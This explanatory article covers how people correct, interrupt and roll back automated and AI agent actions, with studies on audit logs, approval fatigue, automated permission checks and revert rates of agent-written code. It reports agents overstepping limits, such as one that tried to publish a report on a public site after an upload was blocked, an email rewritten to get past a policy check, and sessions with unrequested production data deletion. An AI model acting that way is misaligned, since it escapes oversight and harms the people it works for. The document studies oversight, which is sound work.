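# Human correction and rollback of automated actions in production systems

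## What it means to correct or reverse an automated action

Human correction of automated actions means stopping, changing or undoing something that a computer system does without a person carrying out each step. Production systems are in live use, so their actions change real records, pay out money and take down posts. Many run on fixed rules that programmers wrote years ago. A growing number are AI agents, which use a language model to plan a task and then act through tools, for example to edit a file or issue a payment.

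Handing work to an automated system saves time only if people stop watching every step. The checking still has to happen, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that it moves into the software around the agent, which sets the agent's permissions, keeps its records and determines where a person can still halt the work. Whether a person can correct a mistake therefore depends a good deal on what controls, if any, someone set up beforehand.

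In a hypothetical case, a customer of an online shop reports that an $18 mug in a $180 order arrived broken. The shop's automated support agent refunds the full $180 and marks the whole order as refunded. It then blocks her account from further refunds because the amount looks large compared with her past purchases. The payment, the order record and the decision to block her are all wrong, and each needs a different remedy.

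### Before, during and after

An automated action is easiest to correct before it happens. For example, an agent may draft a refund that is issued only after a clerk approves it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes levels of human involvement that range from reviewing every action to only auditing the agent's work afterwards. At the levels in between, a person may approve significant steps and pause or take over from the agent at any time, or approve only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount. IMDA advises organisations to require approval before irreversible actions, including payments.

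Approval works only if the clerk reads the request. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant prompts produce habit and fatigue, and that a bare "shall I proceed?" leaves out what the person needs to know. A useful request would show the proposed $180 next to the mug's $18 price. It would also have to appear before the payment is sent, since Shi and DiFranzo list misplaced checkpoints among the failures.

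Interruption stops work that is already under way. Suppose the agent has handled 30 of 400 complaints when a supervisor notices that every refund equals the full price of the order. Pausing the agent prevents the same mistake in the other 370, but the 30 payments have already been sent. An interruption therefore often leaves the job half finished, with some actions still to reverse.

Interruption ends and reversal begins when a tool call takes effect outside the system. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) calls this point "action commit". It is the fifth of seven points at which a control system could step in, from the forming of a plan to the sealing of the record. The system can block the action locally before then, but afterwards somebody has to make up for its effects. The paper is a design proposal from a company address,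 and its tests cover the core software rather than agents at work in a business, but the boundary is easy to find in practice. If a shop holds refunds in a queue until evening, action commit happens in the evening, and a supervisor has all afternoon to block them.

### Restoring, compensating and deciding again

Once the action has taken effect, the wrong order record is the easiest part to fix. The shop can roll it back, or return it to an earlier recorded state, if a snapshot (a saved copy from one moment) or an older version exists. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, borrows several ways of ensuring this from databases and file systems. A system can log each operation before applying it, keep every version of the data, correct errors by adding new entries instead of overwriting old ones, or store backups that the agent cannot alter. All of these have to be in place before the mistake. According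 to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), exact restoration also requires that whoever restores the old state already has the authority to do so, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state.

Agents pose a distinct problem because resetting one doesn't reverse its actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's state, meaning its context and accumulated information, from the changes it has made to the world. If an engineer resets the agent to the minute before the refund, the $180 will still be in the customer's bank account. The agent may have no record of paying her, and could pay her again.

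Correcting the payment requires compensation, a new action that offsets the earlier one. The shop might ask for $162 back or deduct it from her next order. Either way, the original payment stays in the books with a second entry against it, and she may have spent the money in the meantime. Software engineers have a standard method for this, the saga pattern, which splits a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with another that counteracts it. Tallam builds on this method but concedes that it can't unsend an email. An apology or a cancellation notice may help, but the recipient has still read the first message. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Devvret Rishi of the software company Rubrik made a similar distinction, warning that bank transfers and anything else outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

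Terms such as "rollback" are used loosely, which can make incident reports ambiguous. Tallam's "rollback" restores a checkpoint and also runs any available compensating actions. A company that announces it "rolled back" a batch of refunds may have recovered the money or only corrected its own ledger. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes an interface that would prevent this confusion for users by showing, before a rollback, which steps the software can restore and which effects it has no automatic remedy for.

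The remaining case is the barred account. Lifting the bar technically takes one change to a database, but somebody first has to judge that the bar was wrong, which requires evidence, a standard to measure it against and the authority to decide. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes intervention as overriding, suspending or disregarding an automated output. Changing the decision may then trigger the other remedies, such as paying a legitimate refund that the shop refused while the bar stood.

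The customer also has to be able to ask for a correction. She never operated the agent and has no access to its records, so she needs to learn that the bar exists, find someone who will review it, and be able to identify the event in question. Published accounts of agents contain little about any of this. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents, 46 of them research papers. They found a clear description of monitoring or activity traces in 37 documents, of recovery in two, and of a route for challenging an action in one, which was about contestable AI in general rather than a running agent. A single person did the coding, the sample was hand-picked, and companies may have procedures that they do not publish. The counts therefore measure what an outsider can learn, and the customer is in roughly the same position.

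### What an audit log has to hold

An audit log records who or what did which action, when, and on what authority. Many logs record too little to support a reversal. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give the example of a database call that appears in the log without its query or the data it returned. The log covers the action, but nobody can reconstruct it. For the $180 refund, a usable set of entries might look like this:

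| What the log holds | In the invented case | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The action, with its details and result | $180 to the customer's card, confirmed by the payment service | Staff do not know how much to reclaim, or from whom |
| Time and reference number | 14:02, refund 7731 | The customer and the clerk cannot find the event |
| Actor and authority | Support agent, under a rule allowing refunds up to $200 | Nobody can tell a broken rule from a bad one |
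| Earlier state | Order marked "paid", nothing refunded | Staff rebuild the record from memory |
| Surrounding steps | An attempt at $18 failed; the agent retried with the order total | The cause stays hidden and the error recurs |
| Further effects | Account barred, notice emailed | The shop recovers the money and leaves the bar in place |

Ordinary logging most easily omits the entry for the earlier state, because a list of events can be complete without it. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that critical tasks should run through a fixed script, which can write an "undo file" alongside its audit trail. The file holds either the original state or the exact opposite operation.

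The steps around an action matter when someone has to decide whether an agent broke a rule. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that rewrites an email after a policy check blocks it, and a person then approves the second version. If the log records only the sent email, an auditor cannot tell a normal run from an attempt to get round the check. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from the log, such as who gave approval, no number of logged events can show whether the agent complied.

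Staff must also be able to trust the log. Nian and colleagues rank its possible protections from weakest to strongest: none, entries that nobody can delete or reorder, entries linked so that altering one breaks the chain, and digitally signed entries that an outsider can verify.

Sources disagree about how much more to keep. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes, and the agent's reasoning traces, including plans it rejected. IMDA cautions that an agent's written reasoning may not accurately reflect why it acted. Reasoning traces may help an engineer look for a fault, but they are weak evidence in a dispute. Shi and DiFranzo object to keeping everything because a complete record of an agent's work also records the customers and employees around it. They would give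 each party a limited view, tied to the same reference number.

### Escalation paths

Escalation transfers a case from the automated system to a person. A working escalation path has a trigger, a recipient, a time limit and a default action if nobody responds in time.

The trigger for human review can be the agent's own request for help or a fixed rule. Requests are weaker, because an agent that mistakes $180 for the price of a mug has no reason to ask. Most systems cannot accurately judge their own limits and may keep control when they should give it up, according to *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems per the EDPS* (2025), the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A rule that sends every refund over $100 to a clerk applies whether or not the agent asks for help. IMDA also suggests triggers for unusual behaviour,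 such as an agent opening a database outside its task.

The recipient needs the power to act as well as a job title. The EDPS checklist includes a formal right for operators to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, and a cap on each operator's workload per shift. The recipient also needs evidence beyond the agent's own summary. Shi and DiFranzo note that a person who sees only that summary may miss the same things the agent missed. For example, most clerks would see nothing wrong with the summary "refund for damaged order".

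An escalation path needs a deadline and a fallback in case nobody responds. In Tallam's scheme, an escalated action stays suspended until the human or other authority responds, and the definition contains no deadline. Tallam does include one in a separate response, "defer", in which the system waits for a condition and chooses another course if the deadline passes. Without a similar provision for escalation, a refund that needs a clerk's approval could be delayed for two weeks while the clerk is on holiday.

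IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when supervisors are unreachable. This suits refunds, where waiting annoys the customer. It is less suitable for actions such as approving urgent medical treatment, where refusal is itself a serious decision that can harm the patient.

### Why a correction rate is not an error rate

Organisations often publish how many automated actions people reversed, and readers tend to take the figure for the number of mistakes. It depends on several other things as well:

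**share reversed = (share wrong × share noticed × share contested × share granted) + share correct but reversed by mistake**

When a reversal requires a challenge, reviewers can reverse a wrong action only if someone notices and contests it. The percentage at each step therefore applies only to the cases left by the step before. Suppose a system performs 10,000 actions and 2%, or 200, are wrong. People notice half of those, or 100, and contest 60% of the ones they notice, which produces 60 challenges. If reviewers grant 80% of the challenges and nobody reverses a correct action, the result is 48 reversals, or 0.48% of all actions.

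In this example, the error rate is 2%, the reversal rate is 0.48%, and 152 wrong actions still stand. The overturn rate, the share of contested decisions that reviewers reverse, is 80%. All three rates are accurate, but a company could quote the reversal rate to suggest that its system hardly ever errs, and a critic could quote the overturn rate to suggest that it nearly always does.

If the error rate doubles to 4% and the share of errors that people notice halves to 25%, there are again 48 reversals and an overturn rate of 80%, even though the system is wrong twice as often. The overturn rate also depends on who complains. If, with the original numbers, 40 more people contest correct decisions and two of them win by mistake, there are 50 reversals among 100 challenges. The overturn rate drops from 80% to 50%, although the system has not changed.

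Frequent and rare overrides can both be warning signs. The EDPS holds that a system which needs frequent intervention to work correctly has a defective design and does not belong in production. IMDA warns that a low override rate may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping decisions. Both can be right, because the rate depends on both the quality of the system and the alertness of its reviewers. The EDPS checklist lists the error detection rate and the override frequency as separate measures, and includes ways to separate these two effects. Auditors can check a fixed sample of logged decisions, such as 10%, covering both favourable and unfavourable outcomes, whether or not anybody complained. In the worked example, a random sample of 1,000 decisions would contain about 20 errors, in line with the true error rate of 2%. Auditors can also plant errors to measure what share the reviewers catch.

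Few published figures come with that sort of check, so each needs some scrutiny. The rate depends on the unit counted. If a refund takes ten tool calls, one bad refund in a hundred is also one in a thousand tool calls. It also matters who did the counting, since a shop can count the challenges it granted but not the customers who gave up. The period should be long enough for people to find the mistake, and a count that closes after a week misses customers who check only a monthly statement. The human baseline matters too. If clerks handling the same complaints got 3% of refunds wrong, an agent at 2% is an improvement, but the comparison holds only if the shop examined the clerks' refunds as closely as the agent's.

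## How often people step in while agents work

Programmers were the first to use AI agents on a large scale, and most figures on human intervention come from their work. A coding agent reads and edits files, runs commands on the programmer's computer and reports back. The programmer can refuse an action before it runs, interrupt the agent midway or object to the result. Somebody who checks every command beforehand has less reason to interrupt later, so no single rate measures how closely people watch an agent.

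### Interruptions in Claude Code

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses two sets of records. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other firms use to build Claude into their own software. The calls came from thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not link them into sessions, so it judged each one in isolation. The second set comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the company could follow whole sessions. To find out why work stopped, it sampled 500,000 human interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic used a Claude model to classify the data because privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting it by hand.

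Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users did so in around 9%. Use of full automatic approval also rose with experience, from about 20% of the time among users with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% among those with 750.

The two trends are compatible because Claude Code's default at the time was to ask before each action. Suppose an agent is renaming a function in 30 files, five of which it should leave alone. A newcomer is asked to approve the first wrong edit and can refuse it, while an experienced user who has switched off the requests sees the edit happen and has to stop the agent. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes coding agents that adjust how often they consult the user, similarly observes that developers often discover how much oversight they want only after working with an agent for a while.

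Anthropic takes the higher interruption rate as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent, but acknowledges that they may instead be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input. Self-selection may also contribute. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start. Nobody knows how many of the uninterrupted turns contained a mistake the user missed.

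Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. This could mean that the agent improved or that people paid less attention. The success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which suggests that the agent improved, although one of Anthropic's own Claude models judged which tasks succeeded.

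### Why people interrupt

Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting an error. In the largest group in Anthropic's sample, 32%, they supplied missing technical context or corrections. This group includes both mistakes by the agent and facts the user had forgotten to mention. In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users stopped it in 7% of cases because they had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% because they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code, and in 5% because they had changed their minds about the task.

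The agent can also stop on its own. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped, it was usually to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather diagnostic information such as test results (21%). Requests for approval accounted for 11% of stops. Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

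In the API sample, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, where approving each step takes far longer. Both figures are probably too high, because manual checks showed that the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

Only 0.8% of the tool calls in the sample, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. Counting by call makes the share look small, because a programming job may involve dozens of harmless file edits for each risky step, and programming supplied nearly half of all the calls. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a job of 100 calls would contain 0.8 of them on average. The 0.8% figure is a rough estimate because Anthropic could not tell which calls were part of a test or see every safeguard in its customers' systems.

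### Corrections after the agent has finished

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) at Stanford have since studied Claude Code with data from outside Anthropic. For *SWE-chat*, they collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs alongside their code. They used only the Claude Code sessions to compare intervention rates with Anthropic's study, and found that users interrupted in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users.

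Users objected far more often after a turn ended than during it. In 45.7% of turns, the user's next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure, such as a new login page that still crashed. Counting interruptions as well, users intervened in 50.2% of turns. Interruptions made up only about a tenth of these interventions, so a company that counts only interruptions will miss most of its users' corrections.

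Baumann and colleagues disagree with Anthropic about how often the agent asks for help. In their data, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since Anthropic's reasons for stopping include requests for test results and passwords. The users also differ, as Baumann's Stanford sample consists of early adopters who work on public projects and volunteered their logs. A language model classified their messages, and the researchers checked its accuracy against human labels.

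Programmers also correct an agent by discarding code it wrote. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote in these sessions survived into a commit, a saved version of the project. The main reason was that the programmer decided not to keep the code. The share rose to 65% where the agent wrote virtually everything that was committed, and Baumann and colleagues say this could reflect better code or less scrutiny.

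Users of other coding tools behave similarly. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot, in which developers seldom specified a task fully at the start and instead managed the agent throughout.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about the agents its own researchers use, includes a figure for longer tasks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Fortune (2026) describes the four to eight hours as the time the agents took, which could mean a very different set of tasks. Either way, the figure excludes failed tasks, where people may have intervened more.

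Interruption rates are much higher per task than per turn because a task can include many turns. If a user interrupts 5% of turns at random, the chance of at least one interruption in a 14-turn session is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. OpenAI's "more than half" and Anthropic's 5% could therefore describe equally attentive people.

### Approval fatigue

Constant approval requests wear down people's attention, as Shi and DiFranzo warned. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds that time pressure can also worsen reviews.

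In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts in Claude Code. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approve 97% of these prompts and reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The rejections show that users don't agree to everything, but the two rates measure different things. Most individual commands are routine and deserve approval, whereas a person may reject a safe plan because they would prefer another design.

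Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

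Anthropic also tested how well people review the prompts that they do see. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that they were under evaluation but not for what. No dangerous command ever ran. The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's counts of where the two disagreed also give the other two cells of the comparison:

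| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated check blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Automated check allowed** | 6 | 110 |

If the human reviewers and the check had both reviewed every command, and either could have stopped it, they would have caught 943, six more than the check caught alone.

Testers also caught fewer of the planted dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts compared with about 17% early on. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the beginning. Even at the early rate, most people missed an obvious danger before fatigue had much time to build up.

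The 13.6% figure may not hold in ordinary work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to lose, while a programmer whose company's files are at stake may read more carefully. The developer of the automated check published the figures in the announcement that made the check the default. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked every command would score 100% and be useless. Anyone choosing between human review and the automated check would also need to know how many safe commands each one stopped. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is wide enough that the automated check would keep an advantage even after large corrections, but the exact size of that advantage in real projects is unknown.

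For the second comparison, Anthropic spent May and June 2026 examining real work sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had allowed the use of their data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained unrequested harm rated 7 or higher, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

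These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose users run 1,000 sessions in each mode, and six in each do serious unrequested harm. If the systems flag 100 manual sessions and 250 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the share is 6% for manual sessions and 2.4% for automated ones, even though the two modes are equally dangerous.

Users also chose which mode to work in, and some keep manual approval for their riskiest tasks. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who returns to manual review whenever a session touches live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions would include more serious accidents no matter how well users reviewed the agent's actions.

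### When an automated check calls for a person

Anthropic introduced the check, called auto mode, as a preview in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The February study therefore describes users who worked without it. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on August 14. On October 22, the company said the same default would reach most of its Claude apps on several of those plans the following week.

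The check examines each tool call for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the user goes back to approving actions manually. In one case at Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

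The limit on blocked actions catches an agent that keeps trying forbidden actions. It does not catch a harmful action that the check wrongly classifies as safe, because only blocked actions count toward the limit. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. At Gusto, roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May contained at least one block. The company sees these blocks as evidence that the check works, although the count does not separate dangerous commands from false alarms. Some customers set their own rules for when a person must be involved. An engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health configured the check never to approve messages to other people, because he does not want the agent to speak for him.

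OpenAI has a similar arrangement for Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may act without permission. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automated reviewer let 713 proceed and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

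In the example, people are interrupted 240 times less often, in line with the company's general figure of roughly 200. Errors among the 713 approvals would need to be counted separately. Trębacz and colleagues note that the proportions vary with the task and the limits of the sandbox. A smaller sandbox would send more harmless actions to review, making the reduction look larger.

### How far companies let agents go

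Outside programming, companies often decide beforehand how many steps an agent may take before a person acts. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues studied this between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). They surveyed 306 people who build agents and narrowed the answers to 86 systems in production or pilot use, in fields including finance, technology and corporate services. They also interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed systems.

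Sixty respondents reported how many steps their agents took before a person intervened. The agent took at most 10 steps in 68% of their systems and fewer than five in 47%. These numbers largely reflect how the systems were designed, since an agent that always waits for approval after four steps has a high intervention rate even if it never makes a mistake. The interviewed teams said they set such limits because problems were complex, agents planned unpredictably and long runs took too much time.

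One agent described in the interviews investigates faults in a live computer system and recommends a repair, which engineers then carry out themselves. Another can read production data and write bug reports but cannot change anything. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had set the sequence of work in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval checks coverage, then medical necessity, then risks, and has freedom only within each stage.

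Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks, and teams with failed or embarrassing deployments had little reason to take part. The 68% figure is based on 60 answers, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points. The survey ended in late 2025, before the tools described above introduced their automated reviewers, so companies may have allowed longer runs since then.

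*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) compared 30 products and found that agents that operate a web browser gave users little chance to intervene midway. Only five of the 30 had a mode for watching critical actions live, and six showed a summary of the agent's reasoning without a detailed record of its tool calls. Low intervention rates for such products would partly reflect the lack of controls.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long task. It recommends that developers set fixed points for human decisions based on risk and reversibility, and relax approval requirements only after an agent has shown that it is reliable.

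### Checkpoints and rewind

A programmer who notices a mistake too late to interrupt can sometimes return to a checkpoint, a snapshot that the coding tool saves automatically. According to Anthropic's documentation, every message a user sends in Claude Code creates a checkpoint, and the user can later return to one by selecting its message from a menu.

Users can restore the files, the conversation or both from the menu. Restoring only the conversation resets the agent but leaves its edits in place, just as resetting the support agent did not reverse its refund. If users restore only the files, the edits are undone but the conversation still describes them.

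Underneath is a simple copying mechanism. Anthropic's guide for developers who build their own agents explains that the software backs up a file before one of its editing tools changes it. Changes made by other means can bypass the backup:

| What changed | What rewind does in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| The agent edited a file with its editing tools | Restores the file |
| The agent deleted, moved or altered a file with a shell command | Generally cannot restore it |
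| A subagent, a helper to which the agent delegated work, edited a file | Usually leaves the edit in place |
| The user edited a file elsewhere, or another session did | Normally leaves the edit in place |
| The file is a link to a file stored in another location | Skips it and shows a warning |

The developers' guide says that rewind can undo a shell command's effect on a file if an editing tool had also changed that file in the main conversation. Rewind also restores edits made by some helpers that run in the foreground, because they count as part of the main session. A user hurrying to undo a mistake can't be expected to remember these exceptions, so they have to compare the restored files with an independent copy.

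The gaps affect a substantial part of what agents do. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, shell commands made up more than 45% of tool calls, and the agent delegated at least one task in 48% of Claude Code sessions. Many shell commands only list or read files, so the share of changes that the snapshots miss must be smaller. But deleting files from the command line to tidy up a project is ordinary work for an agent, and rewind misses those deletions.

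Checkpoints also expire. Claude Code keeps snapshots for the latest 100 checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon Web Services, deletes its checkpoints when the session ends and doesn't track files outside the working directory. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* describes the same three restore choices as Claude Code and the same failure to track file changes made by shell commands.

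Suppose an agent edits a settings file, deletes a folder with a shell command and then removes records from a live database. Rewinding in Claude Code restores only the settings file. The folder can be recovered from a version-control system such as Git, which Anthropic recommends for permanent history, but only if someone had committed its contents. The database records have to be restored from a separate backup.

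## How often merged agent-written code is reverted or repaired

A coding tool's checkpoints mostly help a programmer who is still working with the agent. Once the agent's code has been merged into a project's main version and reached users, reverting or repairing it usually takes another code change. Public software projects keep a record of these changes, so researchers can count how often agents' code needed correcting and compare that with code people wrote.

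### From pull request to release, and back

Suppose an agent writes code to change how an online shop calculates delivery charges. It opens a pull request, a proposal that lists the lines to add and remove. Automated tests run, and a reviewer approves the proposal or asks for changes. Merging adds the code to the project's main version, but customers keep using the old version until the shop releases the new one to its servers.

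Many companies release in stages. The shop might send 1% of its customers to the new version for an hour, then 10%, then everyone. If the shop takes 2,000 orders an hour and the new code breaks the checkout, the first stage affects about 20 orders instead of 2,000. But a small stage is likely to miss rare faults. A fault that affects one order in 500 has only about a 4% chance of appearing among 20 orders.

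The quickest way to withdraw a change is a feature switch, a setting that turns a piece of code on or off without a new release, but it works only if the programmer built it in beforehand. The release system can also compare error rates on the old and new versions and automatically return everyone to the old one if the new one fails more often than a set limit allows, without anyone having to find the faulty line first.

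A revert takes longer because it is a new code change that removes the earlier one, and it normally has to go through tests, review and release. It can break something else if programmers have since built on the code it removes. But without a revert or a repair, the faulty code stays in the main version and may go out again with the next release.

None of these methods repairs data the code has already written. Suppose the shop stores prices in cents, and an agent's change makes it save new products in dollars. An $18 mug goes into the database as 18, and the checkout, which still expects cents, charges 18 cents for it. The sale goes through normally, so error rates stay flat and the release continues. By the time somebody notices, staff have added 400 products. Reverting the code makes the shop save new prices correctly but doesn't fix the 400 already in the database.

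To correct the prices, someone has to find every product saved while the faulty code was live and multiply its price by 100. If a clerk has already fixed the price of one mug by hand, the same correction raises it to $1,800. Restoring a snapshot from before the release avoids that problem but erases every product and order added since. The shop also has to decide whether to ask customers who paid 18 cents to pay the difference. In a count of reverts, all of this would appear as one.

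### Revert rates for five agents

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared agents' changes with human ones in public GitHub projects. It used pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and followed each merged change for 90 days. By its measure, projects reverted 11.5% of human changes, 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex, and 14.5% of those from Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks with little supervision. The rates for GitHub Copilot (12.5%), Cursor (11.4%) and Claude Code (10.5%) were close enough to the human rate that chance could explain the differences.

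An average across all five agents would be misleading because Codex wrote 17,756 of the 23,248 agent changes in this comparison. The combined revert rate is about 7.7%, well below the human rate, but Codex was the only agent whose own rate was clearly lower than the human one.

Kraishan searched for reverts by taking the file that each change had edited most and flagging later commits to that file whose messages indicated a revert. This is practical because Git writes such a message by default when a programmer reverts a commit. But the flagged commit may have undone somebody else's work. Suppose an agent adds ten lines to a settings file that twenty people edit every week. If one of them reverts a colleague's edit a month later, the agent's change counts as reverted even though its ten lines are still there.

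The method also misses some real withdrawals, since a programmer may delete the agent's code by hand and describe the commit as "clean up login page". The rates therefore depend partly on how busy a file is and how people word their commit messages, and the 11.5% figure doesn't mean that projects throw out one human change in nine.

The comparison between agents and people also draws on partly different projects. The human changes came from 810 projects where agents were also active, and those projects contained 9,750 agent pull requests. Since the revert comparison includes 23,248 agent changes, more than half of them must come from projects with no human changes in the sample. If those projects seldom revert anything, they will lower the agents' revert rate whatever the quality of the agents' code. Kraishan also notes that people choose which agent to use for which task, so an agent given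 harder tasks may have more of its changes reverted.

### Repairs to merged changes

A project can also keep a faulty change and repair it. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) counted these repairs for the same five agents over the same months, in more popular GitHub projects. They looked for a later pull request that merged within 30 days, carried a "fix" label and edited at least one of the same files. They found a candidate for 22.9% of agent changes. They then checked whether each candidate corrected that specific change, and verified fixes for 4.5% of agent changes (203 of 4,505).

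Two of the researchers independently labelled 50 pairs of pull requests and agreed on 45. A Claude model then judged the remaining pairs. A researcher rechecked 60 fixes that the model had confirmed and agreed with the model on 54, which lowers the estimate for agents to about 4.1%. The drop from 22.9% to 4.5% suggests that Kraishan's revert counts may be too high, because they also link two changes through a shared file but without a comparable check of each match.

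To compare agents with people, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used only changes whose 30-day window ended by late June 2025, when their human data stopped. Of these, 3.68% of agent changes and 2.34% of human changes had a verified fix. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). This is fairly good evidence of a difference, but the odds for agent changes could be anywhere from slightly higher to more than double.

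Agents wrote 69.6% of the fixes to their own changes. People wrote 27.4%, and other agents wrote the rest. These figures are based on who opened the pull request with the fix, and someone else may have found the fault. For example, a user may have reported a crash, and a programmer may have told the agent to fix it. The 69.6% is therefore weak evidence that agents notice their own mistakes.

Some of these faults may have gone unnoticed before merging because no person reviewed the change. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite earlier work by Duma and colleagues, who found no record of human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. Among changes in the same project that touched a similar number of files, those with ten times as many commits before merging had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix afterwards. A long series of commits could therefore be a reason to review a change more closely.

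### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Agents look no worse than people in one study, apart from Devin, and worse in the other. The results for individual agents are also hard to reconcile:

| Agent | Reverts within 90 days (Kraishan) | Verified fixes within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
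| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |

Codex has the lowest revert rate and the highest fix rate, while Devin has the highest revert rate and a fairly low fix rate. Part of this pattern could be real, since maintainers have no reason to fix a change they have already removed. But the fix rates for Cursor and Claude Code come from only 153 and 63 changes, so their ranking is unreliable.

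Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, examined how such studies reach different answers. They applied approximations of five published methods to the same 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 merged pull requests. The two studies above differ in what they count, for how long, and whether they compare agents with people within the same project. The last difference alone can change the result.

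An agent can have a higher overall revert rate than people even when the two rates are identical within each project. Suppose a busy project reverts 20% of all changes, whoever wrote them, and a quiet one reverts 5%. If an agent sends 80 of its 100 changes to the busy project and people send 20 of their 100, the agent's overall revert rate is 17% and the human rate is 8%. Kraishan compared overall rates, whereas Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents and people project by project.

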